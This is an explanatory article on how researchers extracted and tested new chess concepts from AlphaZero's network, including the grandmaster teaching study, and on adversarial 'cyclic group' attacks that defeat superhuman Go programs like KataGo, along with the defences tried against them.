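For each position, the researchers ran MCTS and paired the line AlphaZero preferred with a worse line from the same search tree. In *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap*, the lines are 5 or 10 half-moves long, and the worse one has to fall short by 0.20 in value or by 10% in visits. Without this gap, AlphaZero's choice between them might be more or less arbitrary.

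Every position along both lines then goes through the network. Call the activations at one layer z₁⁺, z₂⁺ and so on for the chosen line, and z₁⁻, z₂⁻ and so on for the worse one. The concept is the solution to this problem:

minimise ‖v‖₁ such that v · z_t⁺ ≥ v · z_t⁻ for every step t up to T

Here ‖v‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the weights, and T is the length of the lines. Minimising that sum pushes most weights to exactly zero, as the penalty in McGrath and colleagues' probes does. The inequality requires the chosen line to score at least as high as the worse one at every step. If the concept matters only to the player whose plan it is, the researchers compare the lines only at every second step.

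AlphaZero might also choose a line because it prevents something, such as the loss of a piece. For those cases, Schut and colleagues reverse the inequality, which gives the same vector with every sign flipped.

### A toy case

Suppose a layer had only three activations instead of thousands, and the lines were two steps long. These values are invented:

| | Chosen line | Worse line | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
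| Step 1 | (3, 2, 1) | (1, 1, 4) | (2, 1, −3) |
| Step 2 | (4, 1, 3) | (2, 2, 2) | (2, −1, 1) |

The first activation is higher on the chosen line at both steps, while the second and third are each higher at one step and lower at the other. The vector (0.5, 0, 0), which uses only the first activation, scores the chosen line 1.5 against 0.5 at step 1 and 2 against 1 at step 2. The vector (1, 1, 0) also scores the chosen line higher at both steps, but its weights add up to 2 instead of 0.5.

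Unfortunately, (0, 0, 0) does even better. It gives every position a score of 0, which satisfies "at least as high as", and no vector has a smaller sum of weights. An exact solution to the problem as printed would be zero every time. *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* prints the inequality in this form throughout, including its appendix, without adding any condition to exclude the zero vector. Schut's step-by-step account in the thesis uses the same form. The usual remedy is to demand a margin:

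v · z_t⁺ ≥ v · z_t⁻ + 1

With this change, (0.5, 0, 0) is the unique solution to the toy case. The researchers presumably used a similar condition, because they report that their vectors pick out particular positions and can steer AlphaZero's play, and a vector of zeros can do neither. Anyone reproducing the method has to choose their own condition, and the choice may affect which vectors they find.

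### Thousands of weights and a few dozen conditions

In the toy case, two conditions were enough to determine three weights. Layer 19 of AlphaZero has 16,384 activations, but a single pair of lines gives at most ten conditions. To narrow the possibilities, Schut and colleagues add worse lines that branch off from the chosen line at later steps. For lines of ten half-moves, they allow up to five worse lines, giving at most 50 conditions.

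That is still very few, so some vector will nearly always fit, and it may reflect a chance feature of one position. The vector is also tied to particular squares, because layer 19 has 256 activations for each of the 64 squares and each activation gets its own weight. A vector that responds to a pattern on d5 won't necessarily respond to the same pattern on e5, although a player would call it the same idea.

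Another risk is that a vector only tracks how well the player stands, without representing any specific idea. Such a vector would tend to favour the chosen line in every position, because the chosen line is by definition the one AlphaZero rates higher. These problems are why most of the work goes into filtering the vectors.

### Trying the method on known concepts

The researchers first checked that the method could recover concepts people already have. They found each vector using 80% of the examples and measured how often the inequalities held for the rest. A random direction would satisfy an inequality about half the time. In layer 19, the vectors for the presence of particular pieces satisfied 99% of these held-out inequalities, those for themes from the Strategic Test Suite 92%, and those for Stockfish's evaluation terms 76%. For the pieces, ten examples were often enough to get close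 to the full accuracy.

They also steered AlphaZero with the vectors for the strategic themes, using the formula

z′ = (1 − α) z + α β (‖z‖ / ‖v‖) v

where α sets how far the activations move towards the concept and β, which worked best at 0.01, sets the scale. Schut reports that AlphaZero solved more of the puzzles on a theme when they strengthened that theme's vector. The gain was largest for the vectors that had done best on the held-out examples.

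This is good evidence that the method can find directions AlphaZero uses. But each new vector comes from a single position rather than the many labelled examples available for known concepts, so the new vectors could easily be less reliable.

### Can a weaker network learn it?

The first filter tests whether another player can learn the concept a vector represents. This requires prototypes, which are positions that exemplify the concept. To find them, the researchers drew 30,000 positions from AlphaZero's games, ran MCTS on each, and kept those in which the vector again scored the chosen line at least as high as a worse line at every step. A vector that fits only the position it came from will have few prototypes.

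The student is an earlier checkpoint of AlphaZero, saved during training. It has to understand chess but not the concept, and the researchers measured this by its agreement with the finished AlphaZero:

overlap = (prototypes on which both policy heads prefer the same move) / (all prototypes tested)

The researchers used the latest checkpoint with an overlap below 0.2 as the student. They split the prototypes at random into a training set and a test set, then trained the student for 50 rounds to match AlphaZero's move probabilities on the training set. If the student then agreed with AlphaZero on the test set more often than before, it had learned something that carries over to new positions.

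Students trained on prototypes learned the concept's test positions faster than students trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games. In six examples that Schut plots, a student from training step 16,000 came to perform as well as checkpoints from between steps 64,000 and 256,000.

This stage removed 97.6% of the candidates. Schut and colleagues attribute the figure to the rule for choosing the student, which rejects a concept if every available checkpoint already finds AlphaZero's move in at least a fifth of the prototypes. Their explanation suggests that most candidates failed because no checkpoint qualified as a student, rather than because a student failed to learn them. The rule probably also removes vectors that only track who stands better, since their prototypes would be ordinary positions in which even a weak checkpoint often finds the right move.

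### What the student may have learned instead

A network from step 16,000 lacks much ordinary chess knowledge as well as superhuman ideas. According to Kramnik, AlphaZero still misjudged material at that stage. Such a student's performance on the prototypes could therefore improve because it learned ordinary chess.

The comparison with random positions doesn't fully exclude this. Students trained on prototypes also improved more on random positions than students trained on random positions. If a set of prototypes taught one specific idea, its advantage should be greatest on that idea and might disappear elsewhere. The prototypes may simply be better training material, because the student initially gets more than 80% of them wrong but already plays many random positions correctly.

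A stricter comparison would train one student on the prototypes of concept A and another on equally difficult prototypes of concept B, then test both students on both concepts. If each student did clearly better on the concept it was trained on, that would show that the vectors separate positions by idea and not just by difficulty.

### More directions in AlphaZero's games

To judge novelty, the researchers compared AlphaZero's games with those of grandmasters. They took 17,184 positions from each set of games, ran them through AlphaZero's network, and put the activations into two tables, one for each set, with one row per position. The rank of a table is the number of independent directions needed to describe all its rows. For example, if the third activation always equalled the sum of the first two, it would not add to the rank.

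| | Grandmasters' games | AlphaZero's games | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | 730 | 728 | 7,616 |
| Layer 19 (end of the main body) | 7,857 | 8,269 | 16,384 |
| Layer 20 (value head) | 64 | 64 | 64 |
| Layer 21 (value head) | 86 | 88 | 256 |
| Layer 23 (policy head) | 6,544 | 6,771 | 16,384 |

Representing AlphaZero's games in layer 19 takes 412 more directions than representing the grandmasters' games, a difference of about 5%. In the raw input, AlphaZero's games have a slightly lower rank than the grandmasters', so more varied input doesn't explain the difference. The researchers take it as a sign that AlphaZero's games contain concepts that human games don't, and therefore searched for new concepts in layers 19 and 23.

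The ranks show that some directions occur in AlphaZero's games and not in this sample of human games, but that is far from enough to establish 412 new ideas. A direction could reflect an unusual arrangement of pawns, or the long endgames that AlphaZero plays out and people agree to draw. Comparing two samples of human games, say from the 1950s and the 2010s, would show how large a gap can arise between players who share most of their knowledge.

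### Rebuilding a concept from human games

The novelty filter applies the same idea to one vector at a time. A standard technique, singular value decomposition, extracts from each table a list of directions, ordered by how much of the activations they account for. The researchers take the first k directions from the human games, h₁ to h_k, and from AlphaZero's games, a₁ to a_k. They then see how closely a weighted sum of each set can reproduce the concept:

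novelty = min ‖v − Σ βᵢ hᵢ‖² − min ‖v − Σ γᵢ aᵢ‖²

The weights βᵢ and γᵢ minimize each error. The score is positive if AlphaZero's directions reproduce the vector better.

For example, a layer might have two activations, with k = 1, a human direction of (1, 0), an AlphaZero direction of (0.6, 0.8) and a concept of (0, 1). The multiple of the human direction closest to the concept is (0, 0), so the human error is 1. The closest multiple of AlphaZero's direction is (0.48, 0.64), with an error of 0.48² + 0.36² = 0.36. The novelty score is 1 − 0.36 = 0.64.

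AlphaZero's table has more directions, so using all of them would favour it. The researchers therefore used the same number of directions, k, from each table and repeated the test for many values of k. A concept passed only if AlphaZero's directions did better every time. This test removed 27.1% of the concepts left after the teachability filter. Out of every 1,000 candidates, about 24 passed the teachability filter and 17 or 18 passed both.

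The printed formula again needs a small correction. It takes the directions from a matrix whose columns have 17,184 entries, one per position, but a concept in layer 19 has 16,384 weights. Either the directions must come from the decomposition's other matrix, or the tables must have positions as columns.

### New to human games or new to humans?

The filter relies on how AlphaZero's network represents positions from human games, not on what grandmasters were thinking when they played. It can therefore keep a concept that humans already have, or discard one that they lack.

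Strong players know many ideas that rarely reach the board, because their opponents also know them and avoid the positions. A trap that every grandmaster has studied may never occur in a sample of grandmaster games, so its direction would be missing from the human table and the filter could pass it as new. The filter could also reject an idea that humans lack. A position in a human game may allow a strong regrouping that neither player notices. AlphaZero's network would still represent the regrouping, so its direction would be in the human table.

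The comparison is also biased in AlphaZero's favour, because every candidate vector comes from a position in AlphaZero's own games. Directions from those games should reproduce the vector slightly better even if the idea is familiar, which may be why nearly three quarters of the concepts passed. This bias could be measured by extracting some well-known concepts from AlphaZero's games in the same way and counting how many the filter passes as new.

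Schut and colleagues accept that novelty in chess is partly a matter of judgement, since almost any new idea is related to known ones such as sacrifice or long-term weakness. They chose a numerical test to avoid arguing over what counts as new. The test shows that a concept is more typical of AlphaZero's games than of human ones, but only a grandmaster can say whether the concept is new to them.

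### Positions instead of words

For each surviving concept, the method outputs a vector and a set of prototypes, each with AlphaZero's preferred line, but no description. In one prototype, White has a queen and rooks aimed at a weakened Black king on f8, and most players would continue the attack by capturing on h5 with a rook. AlphaZero instead retreats the queen to c1 and begins to move its pieces to the other side of the board. This relieves the pressure on the king and gives Black time to reorganise, but it is the only plan that keeps White's advantage.

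The researchers describe the concept roughly as manoeuvring pieces across the whole board, and warn that any such label oversimplifies. The label also doesn't help a player much, because many bad plans fit it too. A useful rule would specify when to stop the attack and begin regrouping. If the vector contains that knowledge, it is spread across the prototypes, and the reader has to infer it.

To help interpret the new concepts, the researchers built a graph that links them to known ones, namely Stockfish's terms and the themes of the Strategic Test Suite. The weight of a link depends on how strongly two concepts are related and how often they occur together. According to *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap*, they fitted the links by regression and kept the 29% of possible links that were statistically significant at the 5% level.

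One of the new concepts has a positive link to White's space and a negative link from it. The researchers interpret the concept as a plan that gains space and is most useful when White starts with little. The concept also has positive links to and from recapturing, and they suggest this is because the plan often wins material back later.

These readings are plausible, but they were made after the fact, and opposite signs would have been just as easy to explain. Most concepts are linked to many others, and at a 5% threshold some of those links will be due to chance. More importantly, the graph can only relate a new concept to old ones. If it linked a new concept to space and recapture, a player who already understands both would still not know what AlphaZero adds to them.

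### What the search could miss

The method only finds concepts that correspond to a single direction in the activations. Such directions have captured many human concepts, but the method would miss any concept that AlphaZero encodes in a more complicated way. It also looks for one concept behind each plan, although Schut and colleagues acknowledge that a plan may depend on several. If AlphaZero retreats a queen both to protect a pawn and to prepare an attack, the sparsest vector may capture one reason or a mixture of the two.

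Sparsity is a questionable proxy for simplicity. It favours vectors that use few activations, but a single unit often responds to several unrelated things, as with Leela's neurons. A clear concept could need hundreds of small weights, and the method would favour a muddled one that needs only five.

### Repeating the search on Leela

Outsiders can't rerun the study because AlphaZero's code, weights and games are proprietary. The PNAS paper's supplement includes all the prototypes used with the grandmasters, so anyone can check with a strong engine whether AlphaZero's moves are good, but they can't check whether the vectors group those moves by a shared idea.

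No one seems to have published a full replication of the AlphaZero concept search on Leela. The closest work is the sparse autoencoder of Poupart, who released the code. It separated better lines from worse ones only weakly, but this doesn't contradict the AlphaZero results, because Poupart did not select positions on which strong versions of the network disagree and did not filter concepts for teachability or novelty.

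Leela has everything needed to repeat the work properly, including public networks of different strengths and its own self-play games, and large collections of grandmaster games are easy to obtain. Researchers could also extract concepts from one Leela network and test whether another, trained separately, prefers the same moves in the prototypes, which can't be done with a single AlphaZero. If it didn't, the concept might be specific to the first network.

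## Did the grandmasters learn new strategy from AlphaZero's concepts?

Schut and colleagues had no description of the concepts, so they taught the grandmasters by showing them positions and the moves AlphaZero would choose. The published scores are anonymous, but *Concepts Discovered by AlphaZero*, a post on the chess site Lichess, names the four players as Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. Kramnik is a former world champion and Hou is a former women's world champion. Vachier-Lagrave has won the world blitz title, and Gukesh became world champion in 2024, after taking part. Kramnik also co-wrote the study that probed AlphaZero for human concepts, so at least one of the four already knew its play well.

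### Three phases

In the first phase, the players saw prototypes of several concepts as puzzles, chose a move in each, and wrote down their reasoning. In the second phase, they studied the same puzzles alongside AlphaZero's continuations. In the third, they solved new puzzles drawn from the same concepts. The researchers randomly assigned puzzles to the first or third phase and never told the players which concept a puzzle belonged to.

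The players had a fixed amount of time to learn the concepts, and Schut and colleagues think they might have gained deeper insights without a time limit.

Each concept had four puzzles per phase. Three players worked on three concepts each and the fourth on four, and no two players shared a concept. Schut and colleagues preferred to cover many concepts because they couldn't know in advance which ones people could learn. As a result, the evidence for any single concept comes from one person and about eight puzzles.

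An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Player | First phase | Third phase | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 (0%) | 5 of 12 (42%) | +42 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 (33%) | 7 of 12 (58%) | +25 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 5 of 12 (42%) | +17 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 (38%) | 7 of 15 (47%) | +9 |
| Total | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) | +22 |

The published gain for the fourth player is 6 points, which doesn't match a score of 7 out of 15. A score of 7 out of 16 would give that gain, so the 15 may be a misprint or a later correction that wasn't carried over to the last column. The total is almost the same either way. Of the 13 concepts, players improved on eight, stayed the same on three and got worse on two.

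### A queen retreat and a queen sacrifice

In one of the prototypes, described earlier, AlphaZero breaks off an attack and retreats the queen to c1 instead of capturing on h5 with a rook. The retreat threatens nothing, and players learn to keep attacking an exposed king because every pause lets the opponent bring up defenders. To choose the retreat, a player has to judge that the attack won't break through, that the other side of the board offers more, and that Black can't do much with the extra time.

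The second example has a concrete line. It is White's ninth move, and a bishop can go to e3, where it would stand well and help control the centre. The grandmaster who had this puzzle chose that move. AlphaZero first puts the bishop on g5:

| Move | White | Black |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | Bishop to g5, attacking the knight on f6 | Pawn to h6, attacking the bishop |
| 10 | Bishop back to e3 | Castles, which puts the king on g8 |
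| 11 | Knight takes the knight on d4 | Pawn takes the knight on d4 |
| 12 | Queen takes the pawn on d4 | Knight from f6 to g4, so that the bishop on g7 now attacks the queen |
| 13 | Pawn on h3 takes the knight on g4 | Bishop takes the queen on d4 |
| 14 | Bishop on e3 takes the bishop on d4 | |

After White's tenth move, the bishop is on e3, as the grandmaster wanted, and the only difference is that Black's pawn is on h6 instead of h7. The pawn move helps White, although it looks like a free move for Black. Four moves later, White has lost a queen for a knight, a bishop and a pawn, which is 9 points for 7 on the usual scale. White still stands better, but would be lost in the same line if the pawn were on h7.

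The position partly explains the queen sacrifice. White's h-pawn has captured onto the g-file, so a White rook can now attack along the h-file. Black's king on g8 could protect a pawn on h7 but not one on h6, and the bishop that used to guard h6 is gone. White's bishop on d4 also controls g7 and h8, next to the king. White has no immediate win and continues to bring out pieces without its queen. This is rare, because queen sacrifices usually lead to mate or win material back within a few moves.

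Another puzzle for the same concept begins with a quiet queen move to d2. Five moves later, White gives up a pawn on b4, directly in front of its own king, to open lines there on favourable terms. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the link between the two puzzles isn't obvious. They suggest that in both, the moves improve the placement of the pieces and prepare an unusual long-term sacrifice. The player who worked on this concept solved none of its four puzzles in the first phase and two of four in the third.

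### New ideas or known ones?

The players called ideas "clever" and "very nice", and one said a move was "something new". They also found the positions hard, "very complicated" in one player's words, and described one idea as difficult to spot even after seeing the solution. The player who discussed the queen move to d2 explained that the queen protects f4 and keeps a Black knight out of e4, but said the pawn sacrifice on b4 was "not natural".

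Chess players already knew the ideas these comments describe. Provoking a pawn move to weaken a king's position and giving up material for lasting pressure are both standard devices. Schut and colleagues write that the elements of the concept in the last two puzzles are also known from other contexts, but that the players were surprised to see them combined in these positions. They suggest that people learn strong habits about which ideas belong in which positions, and that AlphaZero has different habits. For example, it gives less weight to material and switches more readily from one side of the board to the other.

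*Concepts Discovered by AlphaZero* offers a more sceptical explanation. Its author, who is not identified as a titled player, thinks that people often know the relevant idea and notice it in the position, but reject it because they miss one move in a variation. They may also find it harder to weigh several ideas against each other than to think of them. In the bishop example, a player could easily consider provoking the pawn to h6 and decide against it because the pawn capture on g4 seems to lose the queen. On this view, the grandmasters already knew the concepts but could not calculate as well as AlphaZero.

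This account of that puzzle is convincing, since the choice between g5 and e3 depends partly on a queen sacrifice four moves later. It explains the third-phase results less well, because studying 12 or 16 of AlphaZero's solutions can't have made a grandmaster much better at calculating. Unless the gain was luck, something else must have improved. But that may only have been the players' willingness to calculate strange moves to the end, which would raise their scores without teaching them any new concept.

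### Could the gain be luck?

A simple test treats each of the 103 answers as an independent draw and supposes that the chance of a correct answer was the same in both phases. The best estimate of that chance is p = 37/103, or 36%. The difference between the two phases, divided by its expected random variation, is then

z = (24/51 − 13/52) / √(p(1 − p)(1/52 + 1/51)) = 0.221 / 0.095 = 2.33

Chance alone would produce a difference at least this large, in either direction, about 2% of the time. That figure treats the answers as independent, but some players are better at this kind of puzzle than others, and someone who grasps a concept will probably solve several of its puzzles. The 103 answers therefore contain less information than answers from 103 separate people would, and 2% may overstate the evidence.

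Comparing whole concepts partly avoids this problem. If improvement and decline were equally likely, eight or more of the ten concepts that changed would move in the same direction about 11% of the time. This test is weak because it ignores the size of the changes.

Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12, which would make the result very strong. The average is correct (11 extra puzzles divided by 13 concepts), but the standard error looks too small. Scores rose for eight concepts, stayed the same for three and fell for two. Because scores change by whole puzzles, the smallest spread consistent with these results is five gains of two puzzles, three gains of one and two losses of one, which gives a standard error of 0.32. The average gain would then be about 2.7 standard errors above zero, which would happen by chance about 2%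 of the time. A wider spread would weaken the result further.

So the players probably did get better at these puzzles, although a sample this small can't say by how much.

### What else could have raised the scores

The study had no control group, so it can't separate learning a concept from other effects of the second phase. By the third phase, each player had seen at least a dozen positions in which AlphaZero often preferred a retreat, a quiet move or a sacrifice to the natural continuation. A player could apply that experience to any later puzzle by distrusting the first move that came to mind.

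Schut and colleagues accept that such priming may explain part of the gain. They reply that it should affect top players less than weaker ones, because top players already look for hidden ideas whenever they analyse a position. That seems reasonable, but these players missed three quarters of the puzzles at first, so their usual search often missed AlphaZero's moves. Even a world champion could benefit from learning what sort of surprise to expect.

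The researchers could have checked this without recruiting more players. Each player had at least three concepts, so the researchers could have withheld one concept's solutions in the second phase and still tested that concept in the third. If players improved just as much on that concept, the gain would come from practice or a general readiness for odd moves. If they improved only on the concepts whose solutions they had studied, the case for learning would be much stronger.

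The players' praise can't fill this gap. *Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (Shymanski, Brue and Sen, 2025) uses a chess tutor to argue that almost any explanation makes people more satisfied, whatever its quality. The study taught forks and pins to three groups of online workers. One group saw only the recommended moves, another also received specific explanations, and a third received empty ones, such as a statement that the move was the most advantageous. For the grandmasters, the equivalent of the empty explanation would be a set of strong AlphaZero moves with no concept in common.

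Another problem is that an answer counted as correct only if it agreed with AlphaZero's. A grandmaster who found a different move of nearly equal strength would get no credit, and a player whose score rose may partly have learned which moves AlphaZero tends to choose. Schut and colleagues point out that AlphaZero learned to play the best move, while people have limited time and energy and can exploit the same limits in their opponents. A queen sacrifice that requires twenty accurate moves afterwards can be objectively best but still a poor choice in a tournament.

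The study also ended with the third phase, so nobody tested the players again weeks later or checked whether they used the ideas in their own games. Schut and colleagues call the result a proof of concept and say that statistical conclusions would need a larger study. They studied only the very best players, who are few and have little time, because they suspected that only people at the limit of human knowledge could learn something beyond it.

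### How the study measures up

Success, as defined at the start, requires that the network contain the knowledge, that experts lacked it, and that they can learn and use it. The study's evidence is strongest for the first condition. AlphaZero finds these moves, the vectors come from its own activations, and a weaker copy of the network could learn from the prototypes. It is still doubtful whether each set of prototypes shares one idea. The grandmasters' results can't show this, because a player may solve two puzzles from the same set for unrelated reasons.

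It partly meets the second condition. Four of the best players in the world failed to find most of the moves, and some of the plans surprised them. This shows that they did not apply the ideas in these positions, but not that they lacked them. If a new combination of familiar ideas counts as new strategy, as Schut and colleagues intend, some of the examples probably qualify.

It is unclear whether the third condition is met. The test was suitable because the players had to find moves in new positions without AlphaZero's help, and they found almost twice as many as before. But there was no control, so although the players did better on AlphaZero's puzzles, the reason is uncertain.

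### Teaching experiments since then

As of late 2026, no one seems to have published a second experiment that teaches strong players concepts taken from inside a network. A related paper, *Discovering High-Quality Chess Puzzles with Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026), uses records of how players learn, rather than a network's concepts, to look for puzzles that help people improve.

Press and Golubev (2026), in *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs*, try to provide the kind of verbal explanation that AlphaZero's prototypes lack. A language model proposes properties of a position as short programs, and the method keeps those that hold more often in winning positions than in losing ones. It then explains a move using the properties that tend to appear after that move but not after a weaker one. To check whether an explanation captures more than incidental features of the position,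 they test it on positions from continuations the model has not seen. With Claude Fable 5 as the language model, the average score was 3.1% for explanations written directly and 29.6% for those produced with the new method.

Fifteen titled players compared the two kinds of explanation and preferred the new kind in 60% of 232 judgements, but the margin of error includes an even split. Nobody tested whether the explanations improved their play. Most of the models' lists also included material advantage and the bishop pair, so the method is better suited to explaining engine moves in familiar terms than to finding unfamiliar strategy. Press and Golubev also describe a 2026 study by Cui, Ling and Ng that comes closer to testing whether players can use what they are told. It turned engine lines into written plans and tested whether people could follow them when the opponent replied differently,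 but those plans came from an engine's search rather than from concepts inside a network.

Outside chess, *Experimental Evidence for the Propagation and Preservation of Machine Discoveries* (2025) used a controlled task to test whether people learn a strategy discovered by a machine and pass it on, with human-only groups for comparison. A chess version could ask a grandmaster who had studied the prototypes to teach a player who had never seen AlphaZero's solutions. If that player then improved on the concept's puzzles but not on others, the grandmaster would have learned something specific enough to teach.

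## What do losses to weak opponents show that the networks never learned?

When the grandmasters studied AlphaZero's concepts, an answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move. This is reasonable if AlphaZero's judgement is sound, and its results suggest it usually is. But superhuman Go programs have lost thousands of games to opponents that a novice can beat. In most of those games, the program let its opponent capture a huge group of stones that a simple move would have saved.

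### A loop of stones

Go players take turns placing stones on the points of a grid. Stones of one colour that touch along the lines form a group, and the opponent captures the whole group by filling its last liberty, or neighbouring empty point. In this corner of a board, Black has a ring of eight stones and White has surrounded it:

| | a | b | c | d | e |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | empty | white | white | white | empty |
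| 4 | white | black | black | black | white |
| 3 | white | black | empty | black | white |
| 2 | white | black | black | black | white |
| 1 | empty | white | white | white | empty |

The ring's only liberty is c3. On White's turn, White can play there and capture all eight stones. Black's stones form a cyclic group, because a path from stone to stone can return to its start without turning back. In real games, cyclic groups are usually much larger and have enemy stones inside them. The capture rule is the same for every shape, so a beginner who knows it can count the liberties of a ring as easily as those of a line.

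### An opponent trained to beat KataGo

*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, by Tony Wang and colleagues, describes how to train a weak player that beats a strong program. The training resembles AlphaZero's, but the network, called the adversary, plays only against a fixed copy of KataGo and learns only from its own side's moves. When the adversary searches ahead, it takes the opponent's replies from KataGo's policy head. The researchers could run KataGo's network on any position but did not use its weights. They trained the adversary against early versions of KataGo first, then against stronger versions with more search as it improved.

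Their first adversary exploited the way a game of Go ends, which is when both players pass in succession. KataGo without search passed too early in 99.9% of the games. In a sample of 250 games, its network predicted after its last move that it would win by 135 points on average, when it was about to lose by 86. The researchers then wrote a rule that stopped KataGo from passing while a pass could still change the result, and the adversary lost every game.

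They repeated the training against the patched program, and the second adversary learned to attack cyclic groups. It also beat KataGo without the patch:

| KataGo's visits per move | Adversary's win rate | Games |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 100% | 1,000 |
| 4,096 | 97.3% | 1,000 |
| 1 million | 82% | 50 |
| 10 million | 72% | 50 |

KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players at 4,096 visits. Ten million visits take over an hour per move on a powerful home computer. Wang and colleagues estimated that the adversary needed 14% of the computation used to train KataGo. Tseng, McLean and colleagues later put it at 10% in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024).

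The adversary is a weak Go player. A novice among the researchers beat it, and it held a rank of about novice level after more than 2,300 games on a public Go server. No single Elo scale can describe these results, because the adversary beats KataGo, KataGo beats every amateur, and most amateurs beat the adversary.

In a typical game, the adversary plays poorly from the start and gives KataGo a large lead. The adversary places a small group that looks dead, and KataGo surrounds it with a loop of stones. Over the next hundred or so moves, the adversary surrounds the loop. For most of the game, KataGo usually predicts with over 99% confidence that it will win, and it often detects the danger only one move before the adversary captures the loop.

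More search helps, but it doesn't solve the problem. A Go expert on the team picked ten lost games against an earlier version of the adversary and found KataGo's last chance to win in each. KataGo chose the wrong move in all ten with 1,600 visits, but found a winning move in eight with 500,000. In five positions from games that KataGo lost with a million visits per move, it still chose a losing move after a billion visits. In the chess puzzles where Leela drops a solution it had found, an ordinary amount of search usually brings it back. In these Go positions, the value head keeps rating the loop as safe, which leads the search away from the moves that would save it.

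### A strategy that people could copy

The adversary had trained only against KataGo, but it also won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against another superhuman program, ELF OpenGo. These are low rates, but even the best human players almost never beat those programs.

People can carry out the attack more reliably. Kellin Pelrine, the team's Go expert, learned it from records of the adversary's games and then played without computer help. He won 14 of 15 games against the strongest program on the KGS server, and also beat it after giving it a nine-stone handicap, an advantage with which a professional would almost never lose to anyone. He also beat KataGo and Leela Zero when they were set to 100,000 visits per move. Other players have since used the attack against several more programs. *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* explains the attack step by step, and notes that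 the program often plays elsewhere while the human surrounds the program's stones.

This is a clear case of people learning a strategy from a network. As far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited the weakness before, even though many professionals had used KataGo for years. People learned the strategy from examples and could use it in new games. But the strategy only works against programs, because a human opponent would see the capture coming.

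### What happens inside KataGo

To find the source of the misjudgement, Wang and colleagues compared pairs of nearly identical positions. In one pair, from a real game, changing the colour of a single stone breaks the loop. This changes the score by at most one point and doesn't affect which groups are safe or which moves are best, but many versions of KataGo evaluate the two positions very differently.

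The researchers then compared the activations layer by layer. In layer 26, about two thirds of the way through the network, two or three of the 256 channels differed across the whole board. The same channels stood out in a position they had built by hand, and more faintly in one where the loop was safe. They did not stand out in a control pair where the loop was already broken and moving a stone made no difference to it.

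Those channels also changed when KataGo's developers trained it on cyclic positions, so they are probably connected to the error, but the comparison doesn't show that they cause it. The older and newer networks already differ noticeably around layers 16 to 22, so the mistake may begin earlier. The researchers did not patch or ablate the channels to see whether KataGo's evaluation recovered.

### Going round the loop twice

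David Wu, who created KataGo, has suggested that the network counts a group's liberties by passing information from stone to stone. This would work for any group without a loop. In a line of stones, for example, a count that starts at one end stops at the other.

In the ring above, the stone on c2 touches the liberty on c3. Suppose c2 passes a count of one liberty to d2, which passes it on to d3, and so on round the ring until it comes back to c2 from b2. A person would recognise this as the same liberty, but the network may treat it as a new one and add it to the total. After another trip round the ring, the total would be three. The group would seem safer with each trip, although it still had only one liberty.

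KataGo's input marks groups with only one, two or three liberties, so a miscount of this kind should mainly affect groups with more. This may be why KataGo's evaluation often reflects the danger only just before the capture. But nobody seems to have tested the explanation directly, for example by finding the count in the activations and tracing it around a loop.

In Go Magic's *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, Wu describes another rule that fails on loops, one that players often use to judge whether an eye is real. Eyes are the empty points that a group encloses. A group with two real eyes can't be captured, because the opponent can't fill both at once. An eye is false if the opponent can cut off some of the stones around it and force the owner to fill it in. Under the rule, an eye is probably false if the opponent controls two or more of the four points diagonal to it.

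A shape called the two-headed dragon is an exception to the usual rule. It has two eyes that look false, but the stones around each eye are connected the long way round the loop. The opponent can't cut them off, so both eyes are real and the group is safe. A network that relied on the usual rule would misjudge this group as being in danger. That mistake can't explain why KataGo neglects loops that really are in danger, so KataGo probably makes more than one kind of error. A comment on *Inside the mind of a superhuman Go model*, the study of ladders in Leela Zero, suggests investigating eyes first, because a network only needs to count to two.

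A broader explanation is KataGo's convolutional design. *Beyond the Board*, an account of the defence experiments by FAR.AI, says that such networks may struggle with loops larger than the area they process locally. KataGo also gathers information from the whole board in a single layer, but this summary doesn't specify which stones are connected. Researchers have tested the explanation by building a Go program with a different design.

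### Defences and the attacks that beat them

Since December 2022, KataGo's developers have started a small share of its self-play games from cyclic positions, at first 0.08% and later a few tenths of a percent. Five months later, the original adversary lost all 400 games against a KataGo network with 1,600 visits. But after further training against the improved networks, the adversary won 47% of its games at 4,096 visits.

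Tseng and colleagues tested later KataGo networks and two other defences. One defence trained KataGo and an adversary in alternation for nine rounds. In each round, KataGo played 18% of its training games against the latest adversary and the rest against itself, and then the adversary trained against the improved KataGo. The other replaced the convolutional network with a vision transformer, which can connect distant points in a single layer. The transformer learned from its own self-play games and won two of three games against professionals.

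Each defence worked against attacks that already existed but failed against newly trained ones:

| Defended program | Visits per move | Attack | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | 512 | Gift of two stones | 91% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 4,096 | Cyclic | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 65,536 | Cyclic | 27% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 4,096 | Cyclic | 75% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 65,536 | Cyclic | 56% |
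| KataGo after nine rounds | 512 | Cyclic, new adversary | 81% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | 4,096 | Cyclic, ninth adversary | 59% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | 65,536 | Cyclic, ninth adversary | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | Cyclic | 78% |

The May 2024 and December 2023 networks faced different adversaries, so the May 2024 one isn't necessarily weaker. The defences made attacks harder. The new adversary that won 81% of its games against the nine-round network at 512 visits won only 4% at 4,096. But the nine rounds also seem to have weakened KataGo's ordinary play, since the starting network beat the defended one in 66% of their games.

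The cyclic attacks differ mainly in the shape of the loop and of the stones inside it. These differences hardly matter to a person, because the defence is to capture the stones inside before the opponent captures the loop. Tseng and colleagues say that an amateur can do this virtually every time. KataGo, however, has to learn many of the variations separately.

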